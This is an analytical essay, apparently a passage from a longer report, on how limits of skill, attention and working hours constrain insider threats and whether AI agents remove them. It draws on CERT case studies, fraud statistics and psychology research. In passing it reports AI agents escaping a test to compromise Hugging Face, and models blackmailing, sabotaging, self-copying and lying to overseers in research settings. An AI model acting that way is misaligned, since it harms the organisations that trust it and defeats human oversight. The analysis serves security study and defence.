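# Limits of individual skill, attention and time on what one insider can do, and whether AI removes them

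## What is the limit on what one insider can do?

In security work, an insider is an employee, contractor or supplier with a badge, password or inside knowledge that they could use against the organisation. Insiders have stolen money and trade secrets, sabotaged equipment and spied for foreign governments. Employers try to prevent this by vetting staff, restricting each person's access and watching for odd behaviour. Ordinary human limits also protect employers, though nobody designed them to: one person knows only so much, can attend to only a few things at once and works limited hours. AI systems that can do office and technical work have put that protection in doubt, because an organisation may give such a system its own access and a dishonest employee may use one as a helper.

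Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of Teledata Communications from mid-1999 until sometime in 2000. The Long Island company's software let banks and other lenders fetch consumer credit reports from the three American credit bureaus. His job gave him the clients' confidential passwords and codes, and the FBI said he could use them to download "virtually all the consumer credit reports he wanted".

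That was far more than Cummings could use himself. To make money from a stranger's credit report, somebody has to open accounts in that person's name, redirect the post, order cards and spend on them before the owner notices. If this took one hour per victim, which is a made-up figure and surely too low, Cummings would have needed about fifteen years of full-time work to get through the more than 30,000 victims in the case. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Announces What Is Believed The Largest Identity Theft Case* (2002), prosecutors alleged that he supplied reports, and later passwords and a pre-programmed laptop, to an accomplice, who sold the reports to 20 or more people in the Bronx and Brooklyn and split the price with him. The scheme ran for nearly three years, mostly after he had left the company. Cummings later pleaded guilty, telling the judge, "I didn't know the magnification."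 He had earned roughly $30 a report, according to Neumeister's *Guilty Plea In Huge ID Theft Case*, while the government put the losses at between $50 million and $100 million. At that rate, 30,000 reports would have earned him about $900,000, less than a fiftieth of the losses.

Nobody knows what Cummings would have managed alone. He may have had the skill for bank fraud and preferred the easier money. But he could not have put in all the hours himself, and the harm reached its final size only because other people contributed theirs.

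### Four terms and three neighbouring checks

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The definition therefore still covers Cummings after he resigned. Extended to include machines, the term means a person or AI system that an organisation has given access to its assets and that could misuse that access. An insider in this sense need not have done anything wrong.

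An insider's access is the systems, information, places and people they can reach, with or without permission. Teledata withdrew Cummings's permission when he left, but he could still reach the credit bureaus.

The individual limit is the most harm that one insider can do alone, given their skill, attention and working hours. Researchers who study insider threats already distinguish skill from access. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of the field, adopts a scheme from earlier researchers that sorts warning signs by motive, opportunity and capability. Capability here means the skill an insider has shown on the organisation's computers. Its sample indicators include how much memory a user's sessions consume and how many different applications the user runs. An employee with an AI assistant could score high on both without becoming more skilled.

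The binding limit is the one that stops a plan first, so easing any other changes nothing. Roughly, a plan goes as far as the smallest of what the insider's access, skill and hours each allow. Cummings had more access than he could use, so the codes to a fourth credit bureau would have added nothing to what he could do by himself. A shop cashier with an accountancy degree and free evenings is limited by access instead, since the money in the till runs out long before their skill does. This formula is too simple because the limits affect one another. Skill can make up for a lack of hours, since an expert may finish in an afternoon what takes a novice a month, and a clever insider can sometimes gain more access.

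Three other checks limit insiders. When an organisation splits a task among several people, a lone insider needs accomplices, even if one person could have done all of it. An insider who knows exactly how to make a payment may lack the formal authority to approve it. The risk of discovery limits how long a scheme lasts, and therefore how much harm it does, however much the insider can do in an hour.

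These are hard to separate in practice. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly publishes a study of fraud at work. The 2026 edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, gives a median loss almost six times greater when three or more people took part than when one person acted alone. The median for owners and executives was more than nine times that for ordinary employees. The average scheme lasted about 12 months before anyone discovered it, according to *ACFE's 2026 Report to the Nations Highlights Ongoing Fraud Risks for Organizations*, a summary of the same 2,402 cases by the accounting firm Dean Dorton. Part of the sixfold gap may reflect the individual limit, because accomplices bring labor and know-how as well as a second signature, as the buyers did for Cummings. Larger targets may also attract larger groups.

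### The argument, step by step

The worry about AI and insiders rests on a chain of claims, and each link calls for its own sort of evidence.

1. One person has limited skill, attention and hours. Nobody doubts this in general. Measurement has to show where the limits lie: how long people take to become expert, whether anyone is expert in many fields at once, and how much a person can follow before errors creep in.

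2. These limits keep down the harm that one insider can do. Here the evidence has to come from cases in which a plan failed or stayed small for want of skill or time, and not because the insider ran out of access, lost their nerve or had as much money as they wanted. Court cases are a skewed sample, since the ablest insiders may never have reached a courtroom. And if insiders mostly succeed by walking through a door that somebody left open, skill was seldom their binding limit, and the argument is weak at this point.

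3. Organisations rely on those limits. The place to look is in rules and procedures that would protect less if one worker could do the work of fifty. An example to examine is separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Reliance need not be deliberate. A manager who has never wondered why one clerk could not forge ten thousand convincing invoices relies on the clerk's limits all the same.

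4. Some AI systems lack these limits. This takes tests of how wide a system's skills are, how long a job it can carry through and what many copies achieve together, preferably in something like a real company's network. It is not enough that software needs no sleep. A system that never tires can still lose the thread of a long task.

5. So the safeguards that organisations designed around people may fail against AI insiders and against people with AI help. This conclusion can be false even if everything above it is true. Where access is the binding limit, an insider of boundless skill gets no further than a dull one. Nor does a limit that a machine lacks vanish for the person using the machine, who still has to give instructions, judge the answers and get the result past colleagues. To support the conclusion for human insiders, researchers have to measure uplift: the improvement in a person's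 results when they have AI help, against the same work without it.

The conclusion is worded with "may", so a single broken safeguard would be enough to make it true. Organisations need to know how many of their safeguards would fail and how much harm would follow, which is harder to establish.

### An AI system with its own access, and a person with AI help

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands) or company software. If someone asks about two mismatched ledgers, a chatbot replies with advice, while an agent with the right access opens the ledgers, finds the discrepancy and corrects it. An instance is one running copy of an AI model. Many instances can run at once, and they can take separate jobs or divide one job among them. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on using agents in cyber defence,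 lists steady attention without fatigue and cheap copying among their potential strengths. The list is more an argument for adopting agents than a set of measurements, but a saboteur would value the same traits.

Copies of a model also make it harder to define "one insider". When Cummings needed more help, his accomplice had to find twenty people, any of whom could have talked to the police. A hundred instances of one model working towards the same goal could be counted as a hundred accomplices or, because they share a purpose, as one insider. A safeguard that relies on helpers being hard to recruit works only if the instances do not cooperate.

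The argument covers two kinds of case, and in one an AI system misuses its own access. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey by the security vendor Trellix of 600 heads of security at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of the respondents, 78% include AI agents and machine identities (the accounts that software uses to log in) in their definition of insider risk, and 95% linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident at their company in the past year, though even a trivial link counted. At companies that had incidents, respondents attributed an average of 28% of them to AI or autonomous systems, 29% to deliberate abuse by employees and other trusted users, and 43% to those people's carelessness. Trellix sells security products, and its survey did not measure the damage from each incident.

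Help Net Security cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, as a serious example. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled test and compromised Hugging Face's production systems. Because an agent is an insider only to an organization that trusted it, these agents were insiders at OpenAI but outside attackers to Hugging Face, which had given them no access.

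The cause of the misuse can also vary. On 16 October 2026 CISA and two other US agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed and that would undermine controls, policies or human oversight. The definition excludes agents that an attacker has hijacked with planted commands or a hidden backdoor, according to the summary in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. The exclusion matters little for how much harm is possible, because a hijacked agent could do the same damage as one acting on its own with the same ability and access.

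In the other kind of case, a human insider has the access and the motive, and uses AI to supply knowledge or labour they lack. If Cummings had had such a system, it could have done part of the buyers' work, filling in account applications and answering banks' queries by the thousand, though someone would still have had to collect the cards. Analysts easily miss this case when they study AI systems in isolation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a company named RobotCorp with the British government's guidance on human insiders. The safety case covered what the AI system itself could do, but left out the possibility that it might raise the skills of malicious employees or help another hostile party get into the company's systems.

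### How writers on security came to call AI an insider

The clearest link between the two fields comes from personnel security, the work of managing the risk that trusted staff turn on their employer. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define a human insider as a person who "betrays trust". An organisation shows trust by giving someone access to things it values, and the insider betrays it by exploiting that access, or intending to, in ways that could cause harm. They argue that the same definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity", a change they had proposed earlier in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for a British defence think tank. The glossary entry *insider* from NIST, the US standards institute, already had "an entity inside the security perimeter" in one definition and "any person" in others. Martin and Mercer's contribution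 was to apply the methods and concepts of personnel security to AI as well. They compare human and AI insiders on points such as intention, outside influence, concealment and access, and they look for machine counterparts to vetting and monitoring.

Their definition covers only insiders who betray trust or intend to. The broader sense, which includes anyone who could betray it, is more useful for describing the limit on what one insider can do, because an organisation has to judge the possible harm before anyone betrays it.

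Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to work faster than human ones and to tend to have access to much more information, since organisations deploy them for that purpose. Most AI systems can act on physical objects only through other machinery, which for now leaves them less scope for sabotage or violence. These expectations rest on reasoning, and Martin and Mercer do not estimate the net effect. They also remark that the human insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those whom a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs. They do not say what the outside power adds. If it adds expertise and planning, the remark fits the idea that a lone person usually runs short of both, but it might equally add motive and money.

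Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) go further in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum written for the US government, and argue that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider means harm, and argue that AI models now meet both. The Pentagon has put models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and lied to their overseers, although Pistillo and colleagues caution that such behaviour in adversarial tests need not carry over to real use. Most US insider-risk rules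 refer to "a person", which leaves what they call a coverage gap.

Official guidance reflects the gap they describe. In September 2026, CISA revised its main guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (2026) both note that the new passages on AI cover its use to manipulate or deceive, but not its wider role in insider incidents.

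Replacing "person" with "entity" would close a gap in a rule's wording, but it would not help if the rule works only because people are slow. Martin and Mercer show that an AI system can fit the definition of an insider, and Pistillo and colleagues show that it can have the same sort of access as a human insider and commit the same sorts of harm. Neither team measures whether the possible harm is equally large. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the risk from AI may be higher, but their reason is that programmes exist to catch human insiders and not AI ones.

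Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems lack human limits. If the two risks were indistinguishable in size as well as in kind, an organisation could do roughly what Pistillo and colleagues recommend, extending its existing vetting and monitoring to AI models, and expect about the same protection. But if an AI insider can do in a night what would take a person years, those measures could work as designed and still come too late.

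## What limits one person's expertise, attention and working hours?

Economists and psychologists have measured all three limits, though hardly ever with criminals in mind. The best evidence on expertise comes from inventors. Much of the evidence on attention comes from volunteers watching for faint signals, and a well-known study of working hours used the output of British munitions workers in the First World War. Unlike these people, an insider works in secret and cannot ask colleagues for help, so the same limits probably restrict an insider more. But an insider may need far less skill than an inventor.

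### Expertise

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the observation that nobody is born with the knowledge of their field. A parent can sign over a factory, but the heir still has to learn how to run it. Jones also observes that the amount to learn varies between fields and over time. An earlier version of the paper (Jones, 2005) adds that a person absorbs information at a limited rate and has limited capacity and "limited time on earth".

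His model goes from there to larger teams in five steps.

1. Picture all the knowledge behind one kind of product as a circle. For aeroplanes the circle takes in fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. Jones calls the amount of knowledge in the circle its depth, D, and assumes that D grows as technology advances.

2. A newcomer decides what fraction of the circle to learn, which is their breadth, b. The education costs E = (b × D)^ε, where ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost climbs as the person learns more.

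3. Broader people have more good ideas and earn more from them, so they weigh the extra income against the extra cost. In the model they end up spending a constant share of lifetime income on education. As incomes grow, each generation therefore buys more of it.

4. Turning the cost formula round gives b = E^(1/ε) / D. More education widens a person's expertise and greater depth narrows it. If depth grows fast enough, each generation learns more than the last and still covers a smaller part of the circle.

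5. Putting an idea into practice takes the whole circle. A person who covers half of it needs a partner, and in general the team has 1/b members, rounded up.

Suppose ε is 1 and an inventor covers half the circle, so a team needs two people. If depth then doubles while education rises by 50%, the next inventor covers three-eighths of the circle and a team needs three people.

Jones tested the model on the 2.9 million utility patents (ordinary patents for inventions) that the US patent office issued between 1963 and 1999. The records name inventors only from 1975 onwards, on about 2.1 million patents. They do not give ages, so Jones looked up names and postcodes on a public-records website and found a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors. To be reasonably sure of catching a person's first patent, he kept only inventors who first appeared in the records after 1985 and were 25 to 35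 at the time. He measured specialisation by how often a lone inventor's next patent fell in a different technical field.

| What Jones measured | Sample | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | about 2 million patents, 1975–1999 | from 1.73 to 2.33, up 35% |
| Age at first patent | 6,541 inventors, 1985–1999 | up 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor switches field | 215,855 pairs of consecutive patents, 1975–1993 | average 53.5%, falling by about 6% of that per decade |

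Team size rose in all 36 technology categories, and field-switching fell in 34 of them. Jones also compared fields, using the chain of earlier patents behind each new one as a rough measure of depth. Inventors in fields with longer chains worked in bigger teams and switched fields less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, and patents for amusement devices had 1.41. The typical age at first patent was 29 in almost every category, although deeper fields might be expected to take longer to learn. In the model, this happens because people enter the easier fields until lifetime incomes are equal across fields. Everyone then gets about the same amount of education, and people in deeper fields specialize more narrowly.

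The age figures are the weakest evidence, because postcodes appear only on patents whose inventors had not yet signed over the rights, so the sample leans towards people working independently. Bigger teams could have other causes, such as cheaper communication or more generous sharing of credit. Jones concedes that each trend has other possible explanations, but argues that the combination is hard to explain without a growing burden of knowledge. If there were no more to learn than before, extra education should have made people broader, but they became more specialised.

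The burden of knowledge applies to inventors because they have to reach the edge of what anyone knows. An insider who copies a customer list before leaving a job doesn't need to do that, and a bookkeeper's ordinary training is enough to forge an invoice. The burden should limit insiders when a plan crosses several technical fields, such as quietly altering a plant's control software so that the machinery wears itself out. That takes a programmer's knowledge, a process engineer's knowledge and some idea of what the maintenance crew will notice.

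### Why firms divide knowledge among people

Firms have an answer to the same limit, which is to employ many people who each know a part. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, asked how far this should go. Suppose n people share out a set of tasks. Each of them practises fewer tasks and becomes better at them, so the benefit per person, B, rises with n. It also rises with H, the general knowledge that workers have. But the cost of coordination per person, C, rises with n as well, because people in larger groups shirk, hold out for a bigger share and misunderstand one another. Net output per person is

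y = B(H, n) − C(n)

and the best team is the one where a further member would add as much to cost as to benefit. Becker and Murphy assume that when knowledge grows, an extra specialist becomes more valuable. Teams then get larger and each member's range gets smaller. By their figures, probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, against more than 75% of American physicians by about 1990.

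Their account of coordination costs applies fairly well to crime, which they do not discuss. They write that these costs depend on whether workers trust each other and whether contracts hold. Thieves cannot sue one another or count on one another's silence, so a criminal team should stay smaller than a lawful team doing similar work, and go without skills it could have used.

Garicano (2000) argues in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* that when it is hard to find the person who can solve a given problem, a firm does best to teach its front-line workers to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up to specialists. A clerk in such a firm is well placed to run a fraud made of routine transactions, but if a rare problem comes up, the clerk has to solve it alone or show it to a supervisor.

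In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard describe a hierarchy as a way for people to apply their knowledge through other people's time. They estimate that it raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%. A dishonest partner or director can also use the time of subordinates who don't know what they are helping with. This may partly explain why owners and executives cause much larger losses than ordinary employees in the fraud examiners' figures, although executives also have more authority and access to more money.

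### Attention

Working memory holds the few things a person can keep in mind while using them. Psychologists measure it in chunks, where a chunk is whatever the person treats as one item. In 1956, Miller estimated its capacity at about seven chunks. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviews a wide range of experiments and argues that the true capacity is three to five chunks, averaging about four. People reach the higher number when they can rehearse the items or use long-term memory to join them together, so Cowan relied on conditions that prevent both.

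Working memory holds a limited number of chunks, so how much information a person can keep in mind depends on their expertise. The letters FBICIANSA are nine items to most people but three to anyone who recognizes the names of American agencies. Insiders have this advantage in their own trade but lose it when a plan requires an unfamiliar skill, and they must then keep track of each detail separately. They can write the details down, but the notes are evidence of the plan.

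An insider also has to switch between the official job and the plan. Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed people a letter and a digit together, and on every second trial people had to switch between judging the letter (vowel or consonant) and judging the digit (odd or even). Answers took very roughly a fifth of a second longer after a switch, even though everyone knew it was coming. Extra time to prepare reduced the delay but did not remove it. The experiment establishes that switching slows people even on trivial tasks. A delay that short would not matter to a fraudster, but the experiment does not show how long an accountant would need to resume a half-finished forgery after a day of honest work.

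Keeping watch for something rare is harder still. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunting U-boats over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as a patrol went on, though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, which simulated a radar display, people spent two hours watching a pointer for occasional double-length jumps. According to the survey chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Urging people to pay attention did not help, but a telephone call or a half-hour break restored their performance, according to the review *The vigilance decrement* (2025).

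Later studies repeatedly confirmed the fall, and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about what it consists of. A watcher may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from noise (a loss of sensitivity), or because they can still tell them apart as well as before but have become more reluctant to say "yes". Only a loss of sensitivity means that the person can no longer do the task as well. In a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues pooled 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. The average fall was 0.73 standard deviations, and the median was 0.55.

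Thomson and colleagues challenged this in 2016, arguing that many modern vigilance tasks are too easy. People raise so few false alarms at the start that the number can hardly fall. If they then become more reluctant to report a signal, only their correct detections drop, and the standard formulas wrongly show a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* reports this objection, along with the criticism that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the older literature.

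McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied the strength of the signals and compared the first and last stretches of a watch. In 99 young adults they found evidence of lost sensitivity, greater reluctance to report a signal, and lapses in which a person was not attending at all. The size of the decline depends heavily on the task. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* found very little change, and in one experiment people who had practised a task until it became automatic held steady throughout. When people had to watch three displays at once, however, their performance declined from the first signal.

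An insider who must spend hours watching for new audits or changes to password policy will miss some of them. Security guards watching monitors also have lapses in attention, so these lapses may help a patient insider as often as they hurt one.

### Hours

A person's output stops rising much well before they run out of hours in the week. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analyses records that investigators collected on mostly female workers in British munitions factories during the First World War. The records suit this question because they measure output and the factories varied weekly hours considerably. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week, then more and more slowly. A 70-hour week yielded little more than a 56-hour week.

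Pencavel's workers did repetitive physical jobs under wartime pressure, so the exact threshold may not apply to office work. They also worked long hours at a single job, so their results don't show how well a person would do a second, different job in the evenings. The change of work might be a relief, or the strain of concealment might make the fatigue worse. Still, an employee with a 40-hour job who spends another ten hours a week plotting is near the point where the workers' hourly output began to fall.

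Sleeping less frees up time for work but impairs performance. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) assigned 48 healthy adults to eight, six or four hours in bed a night for two weeks, or to three days with no sleep at all. One of their main measures was the number of slow responses on a test in which people press a button as soon as a timer appears. By the end, people on six hours or fewer had deteriorated as much as people who had gone without sleep for up to two nights. They were largely unaware of this, and their ratings of their own sleepiness levelled off while their performance kept getting worse. An insider who cuts back on sleep may therefore not realise that they are becoming more likely to make a mistake that a colleague will notice.

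### A plan that needs four skills and 2,000 hours

Suppose a plan needs four unrelated skills and 5% of employees have each one. If having one skill doesn't affect the chance of having another, about 6 employees in a million have all four, and about one in sixteen firms with 10,000 employees would have such a person. If the plan also takes 2,000 hours of work and an insider can hide ten hours a week, it would take 200 weeks, or almost four years.

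Pencavel's figures suggest that the insider would gain only modestly by working every evening and weekend as well. If a 70-hour week is worth 56 hours, the insider gets at most 16 useful hours beyond a 40-hour job, and the plan still takes close to two and a half years. At ten hours a week, the insider would finish only about a quarter of the work in the roughly 12 months that the average fraud goes undetected.

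The sum is useful for showing how quickly small fractions multiply, but several of its assumptions are wrong in ways that favour the employer.

Somebody who can program is more likely than the average employee to understand networks and databases, and a person who picks up one technical skill easily tends to pick up others. Suppose 5% of employees still have the first skill, but half of those people have the second, half of those the third and half of those the fourth. The firm would then have about 62 people with all four, a thousand times the earlier estimate.

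A person can also learn a skill they lack. Under the original assumption of independence, the same firm has about five employees with at least three of the four skills, so each lacks at most one. If the missing skill takes 500 hours to learn, the plan grows from 200 weeks to 250. Whether learning it is worth the extra time depends on how much of the skill the plan requires. A few weeks' study may be enough to fool a busy reviewer, but reading can't replace years of practice at a lathe.

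The insider can also rely on other people's skills, as Philip Cummings did when he left the fraud itself to others. Partners add hours too, so two people who each hide ten hours of work a week finish in under two years if the work divides neatly. But that no longer measures what one insider can do alone.

The example also starts with a plan and then matches people to it, whereas real insiders start with their own skills and access and look for something to do with them. If there were a hundred harmful plans, each needing a different set of four skills, the firm could expect about six employees to match one of them. Few workplaces have a hundred possible plans that each need four rare skills, but most have many that need one common skill.

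In one respect the calculation overstates the employer's risk, because it counts everyone with the right skills, including people who have no access to anything worth taking and the large majority who would never try.

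## Did lack of skill or time hold back insiders who were caught?

In most known fraud cases, the insider didn't need rare skills or much time. In recorded American cases, bank insiders usually stole with the same commands they used in their jobs. By contrast, most people who set out to wreck an employer's computers held technical jobs. But those jobs also bring far-reaching access, so it is hard to tell how much the skill itself mattered.

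### Fraud at banks

In 2002 the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, began a joint study of insider cases with CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2004) reports the first results. It covers 23 incidents involving 26 insiders at banks, credit unions and similar firms between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen incidents were frauds, four were thefts of intellectual property and four were sabotage. The researchers used court records, investigators' reports and interviews to trace each incident back from the harm to the moment when the insider first had the idea.

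In 87% of the cases the insider used simple, legitimate commands. For example, two credit union employees who had permission to update customers' credit reports took money to delete bad marks and add false good ones, and the fraud losses came to more than $215,000. Only two of the 23 cases involved a script or program, and the researchers found no evidence that any insider had scanned a system for weak points beforehand. In 70% of the cases insiders exploited, or tried to exploit, weaknesses in applications or procedures, such as a rule that let staff override a check.

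Only 23% of the insiders held technical jobs, and 39% did not know what technical security measures their employer had. The true share who did not know is probably higher, because the 39% is ten of all 26 insiders, and the researchers had this information for only 20 of them. An insider could evidently do a lot without understanding the defences.

People in technical jobs committed all four acts of sabotage. Randazzo and colleagues say these four were the only insiders in such jobs, but they also put the share at 23%, which is six people out of 26. If six is right, the other two technical employees committed fraud or theft. Both counts are very small.

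The evidence suggests that most people who committed fraud already had all the skill their scheme required. That doesn't show that access was the binding limit in ordinary fraud, because more skill might still have gained them more. One case in the same study suggests that it could have gained them a great deal. A currency trader with a college minor in computer science wrote much of the software that his bank used to record, confirm and audit trades. He built it to hide his illegal trades and kept changing it as he needed new ways to hide them. He cost the bank over $600 million between 1997 and 2002. Like Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, he knew from the inside how his employer checked its traders. His position also helped him. His supervisor also managed the auditors, who were told to stop raising concerns for fear that the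 trader would resign.

Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) found much the same pattern in *Insider Threat Study*, which analysed 80 fraud cases from 2005 onwards, most of them from banks and other financial firms. (The lead author is Adam Cummings, not the Philip Cummings of the credit report case.) Insiders committed 67 of the frauds and outsiders the other 13. In 57 of the 80 cases (71%), the person misused authorised access or got round a procedure by non-technical means. Only six cases involved someone in a technical job, three on help desks and three in programming, and four of the six needed no technical method.

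One of the programmers, the lead software developer at a credit card company, used his programming skill to get around a rule in its rewards scheme. The scheme barred corporate accounts from earning points because they spent so much. He guessed a colleague's password, used the account to plant a backdoor (a hidden way round the software's checks) and linked his own accounts to those of several large companies. He collected about 46 million points this way. To turn them into money, he had to redeem them for gift cards and sell the cards in online auctions, which took time and left a trail. He had made $300,000 when the company's investigators caught him.

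### How much time fraud took

Cummings and colleagues also found that frauds lasting 32 months or longer averaged 58 thefts each, or fewer than two a month, excluding one person who stole 756 times. That person's fraud ran for 47 months, so even they stole about 16 times a month, less than once per working day.

Most of these people probably did not lack time. The researchers suggest that longer frauds escaped notice because the insider took less each month. One accountant added a fake employee to a client's payroll and collected that employee's pay for six years. She took more than $100,000, which she said she needed for daily expenses and credit card debt. Larger payments would presumably have taken her no more time, but they would have been easier to spot, and she may not have wanted more money.

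Counting thefts leaves out the work of hiding them. More than one insider altered customers' bank statements and delivered them by hand. A person running fifty such schemes at once would have had to keep fifty sets of false statements consistent. None of these cases shows an insider trying that, so we can't tell from them how many schemes one person could have managed.

Most of these insiders also worked without partners. Cummings and colleagues found collusion in 16% of cases, and only one case involved two insiders working together. But in 74% of the incidents in the earlier 2004 study, someone else who took part or stood to benefit knew at least something of the plan. The two results may be compatible, since people can know about a plan without joining it, but some of the insiders in the 2004 study may have had help.

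### Sabotage

Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, looked at 49 cases from the same years in which the insider's main aim was to damage the organisation or harm a particular person. Of these insiders, 86% held technical jobs at the time or before they left, mostly as system administrators, programmers and engineers. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, describe these cases as among the more technically sophisticated in the whole project.

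| | Banking and finance, 2004 | Sabotage, 2005 | Financial fraud, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Randazzo and colleagues | Keeney and colleagues | Cummings and colleagues |
| Cases | 23 | 49 | 80 |
| People in technical jobs | 23% | 86% | 8% |
| Simple methods | 87% used simple, legitimate commands | 61% used only unsophisticated methods | 71% misused granted access or bypassed a procedure without technical means |

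Each study defined simple methods differently, so only the broad contrast in jobs is safe to compare. The samples also overlap. Four of the 49 sabotage cases came from banking and finance, and both reports describe an administrator who locked a credit union out of its system for three days.

The simplest explanation, that skill decided who could commit sabotage, is probably partly true, but it has three problems.

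Most saboteurs used simple methods. Keeney and colleagues found that 61% relied entirely on ordinary user commands, exchanges of information or weaknesses in physical security. The other 39% used at least one more advanced technique, such as a script or a toolkit. Simple methods can still require technical knowledge, though. In one case in the banking study, a dismissed information systems specialist logged in the same evening and typed commands until the system shut down. A bank teller would not have known which commands to type.

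When they were hired, 57% of the saboteurs also received full administrator access, and another 33% received some other privileged access. A payroll clerk with an equal grudge would have lacked both the knowledge and the permissions, so the effects of the two can't be separated using the case files.

Most of the victims employed many technical people, since 63% of the organisations in the 2005 study were in information and telecommunications. If half the staff at a typical victim held technical jobs, the 86% figure would mean that technical staff turned saboteur about six times as often as their colleagues. If 80% did, the ratio would be only about one and a half. The researchers did not report the actual proportion.

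The best evidence that skill mattered on its own comes from people who used it to get back in after losing their permission. Only 43% of the saboteurs had authorised access at the time of the attack. Some of the others got in because nobody had closed their accounts, while others had prepared a way back in. Moore and colleagues studied 30 of the sabotage cases in more detail and found that 75% of the insiders had created access paths that their employer did not know about, for example by setting up secret accounts or installing a modem.

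Software also let one person do the work of many long before modern AI. A disgruntled employee of an international financial company planted a logic bomb, code that waits for a set time or event and then does damage. In March 2002 it deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers, and the company spent about $3 million on repairs. According to *Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008), he spread the code through the company's standard software distribution system, which let him put it on more machines than one person could have reached by hand in a night.

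Cappelli and colleagues found programming techniques in only 15 of the more than 200 cases in CERT's database, and most of the 15 were sabotage. Only two of the people worked as programmers. The others included five system administrators, two students and a salesman. At least two insiders did harm with code that somebody else had written. The salesman installed a keystroke logger that an accomplice at a rival firm had emailed him, and a computer technician downloaded a virus from the internet and put it into software for five customer sites.

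Several of these attacks failed or fell short because of the attacker's own mistakes. A system administrator who feared layoffs hid code that would have wiped critical data from more than 70 servers on his next birthday, which could have put customers' health at risk. Because of a programming error, the code did nothing. He allegedly fixed it six months later and set it for his following birthday, but a colleague investigating a system fault found it first. Another administrator planted a logic bomb and framed his supervisor for it. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), a set of training slides, he deleted system logs to hide what he had done but forgot one, which investigators used to identify him.

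These are the clearest cases in the collection of an insider limited by skill or attention. Such cases are rare, at least among recorded ones.

### The cases that never reached a file

The studies drew on court records, news reports and Secret Service files, so they cover only insiders whom somebody noticed and reported. Cummings and colleagues chose cases that had almost all ended in conviction, because these gave more reliable information. They warn that an employer is most likely to go to court when the loss is large or the employer has a good chance of recovering money.

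The *Insider Threat Overview* reports a 2017 survey of 510 organisations, in which 76% of insider incidents were handled internally, without legal action or the police. When organisations explained why they had not taken legal action over cybercrimes of any kind, 44% said they could not identify the culprit and 40% said the damage was too small. Leaving out the cases that never reached the law could therefore make insiders look either less or more skilled than they are, because those cases probably include some of the most skilled insiders, who were never identified, as well as many clumsy or half-hearted attempts that did little damage.

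More data of the same sort will not solve this. By 2017 CERT had recorded over 1,600 incidents, many times the number in the early studies. According to the Software Engineering Institute, sabotage is usually the most technical type of insider attack and technical staff usually carry it out, which agrees with the 2005 study. But the statistics in Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) still leave out dismissed and settled cases and come mainly from federal criminal courts.

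A worse problem for the argument about human limits is that the most telling cases go unrecorded. Suppose a payroll clerk would like to rewrite the payroll software but doesn't know how, so she does nothing. Her lack of skill has protected her employer, but no database of crimes will include her. The studies can show that many people commit fraud without special skill, but not how many other plans people dropped because they lacked it.

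Cases with a long public record allow a closer look, although famous insiders are even less typical than convicted ones. Ana Montes, Edward Snowden and Bruce Ivins are useful examples because they might have been limited by memory, reading time and laboratory work, respectively.

### Ana Montes and the limits of memory

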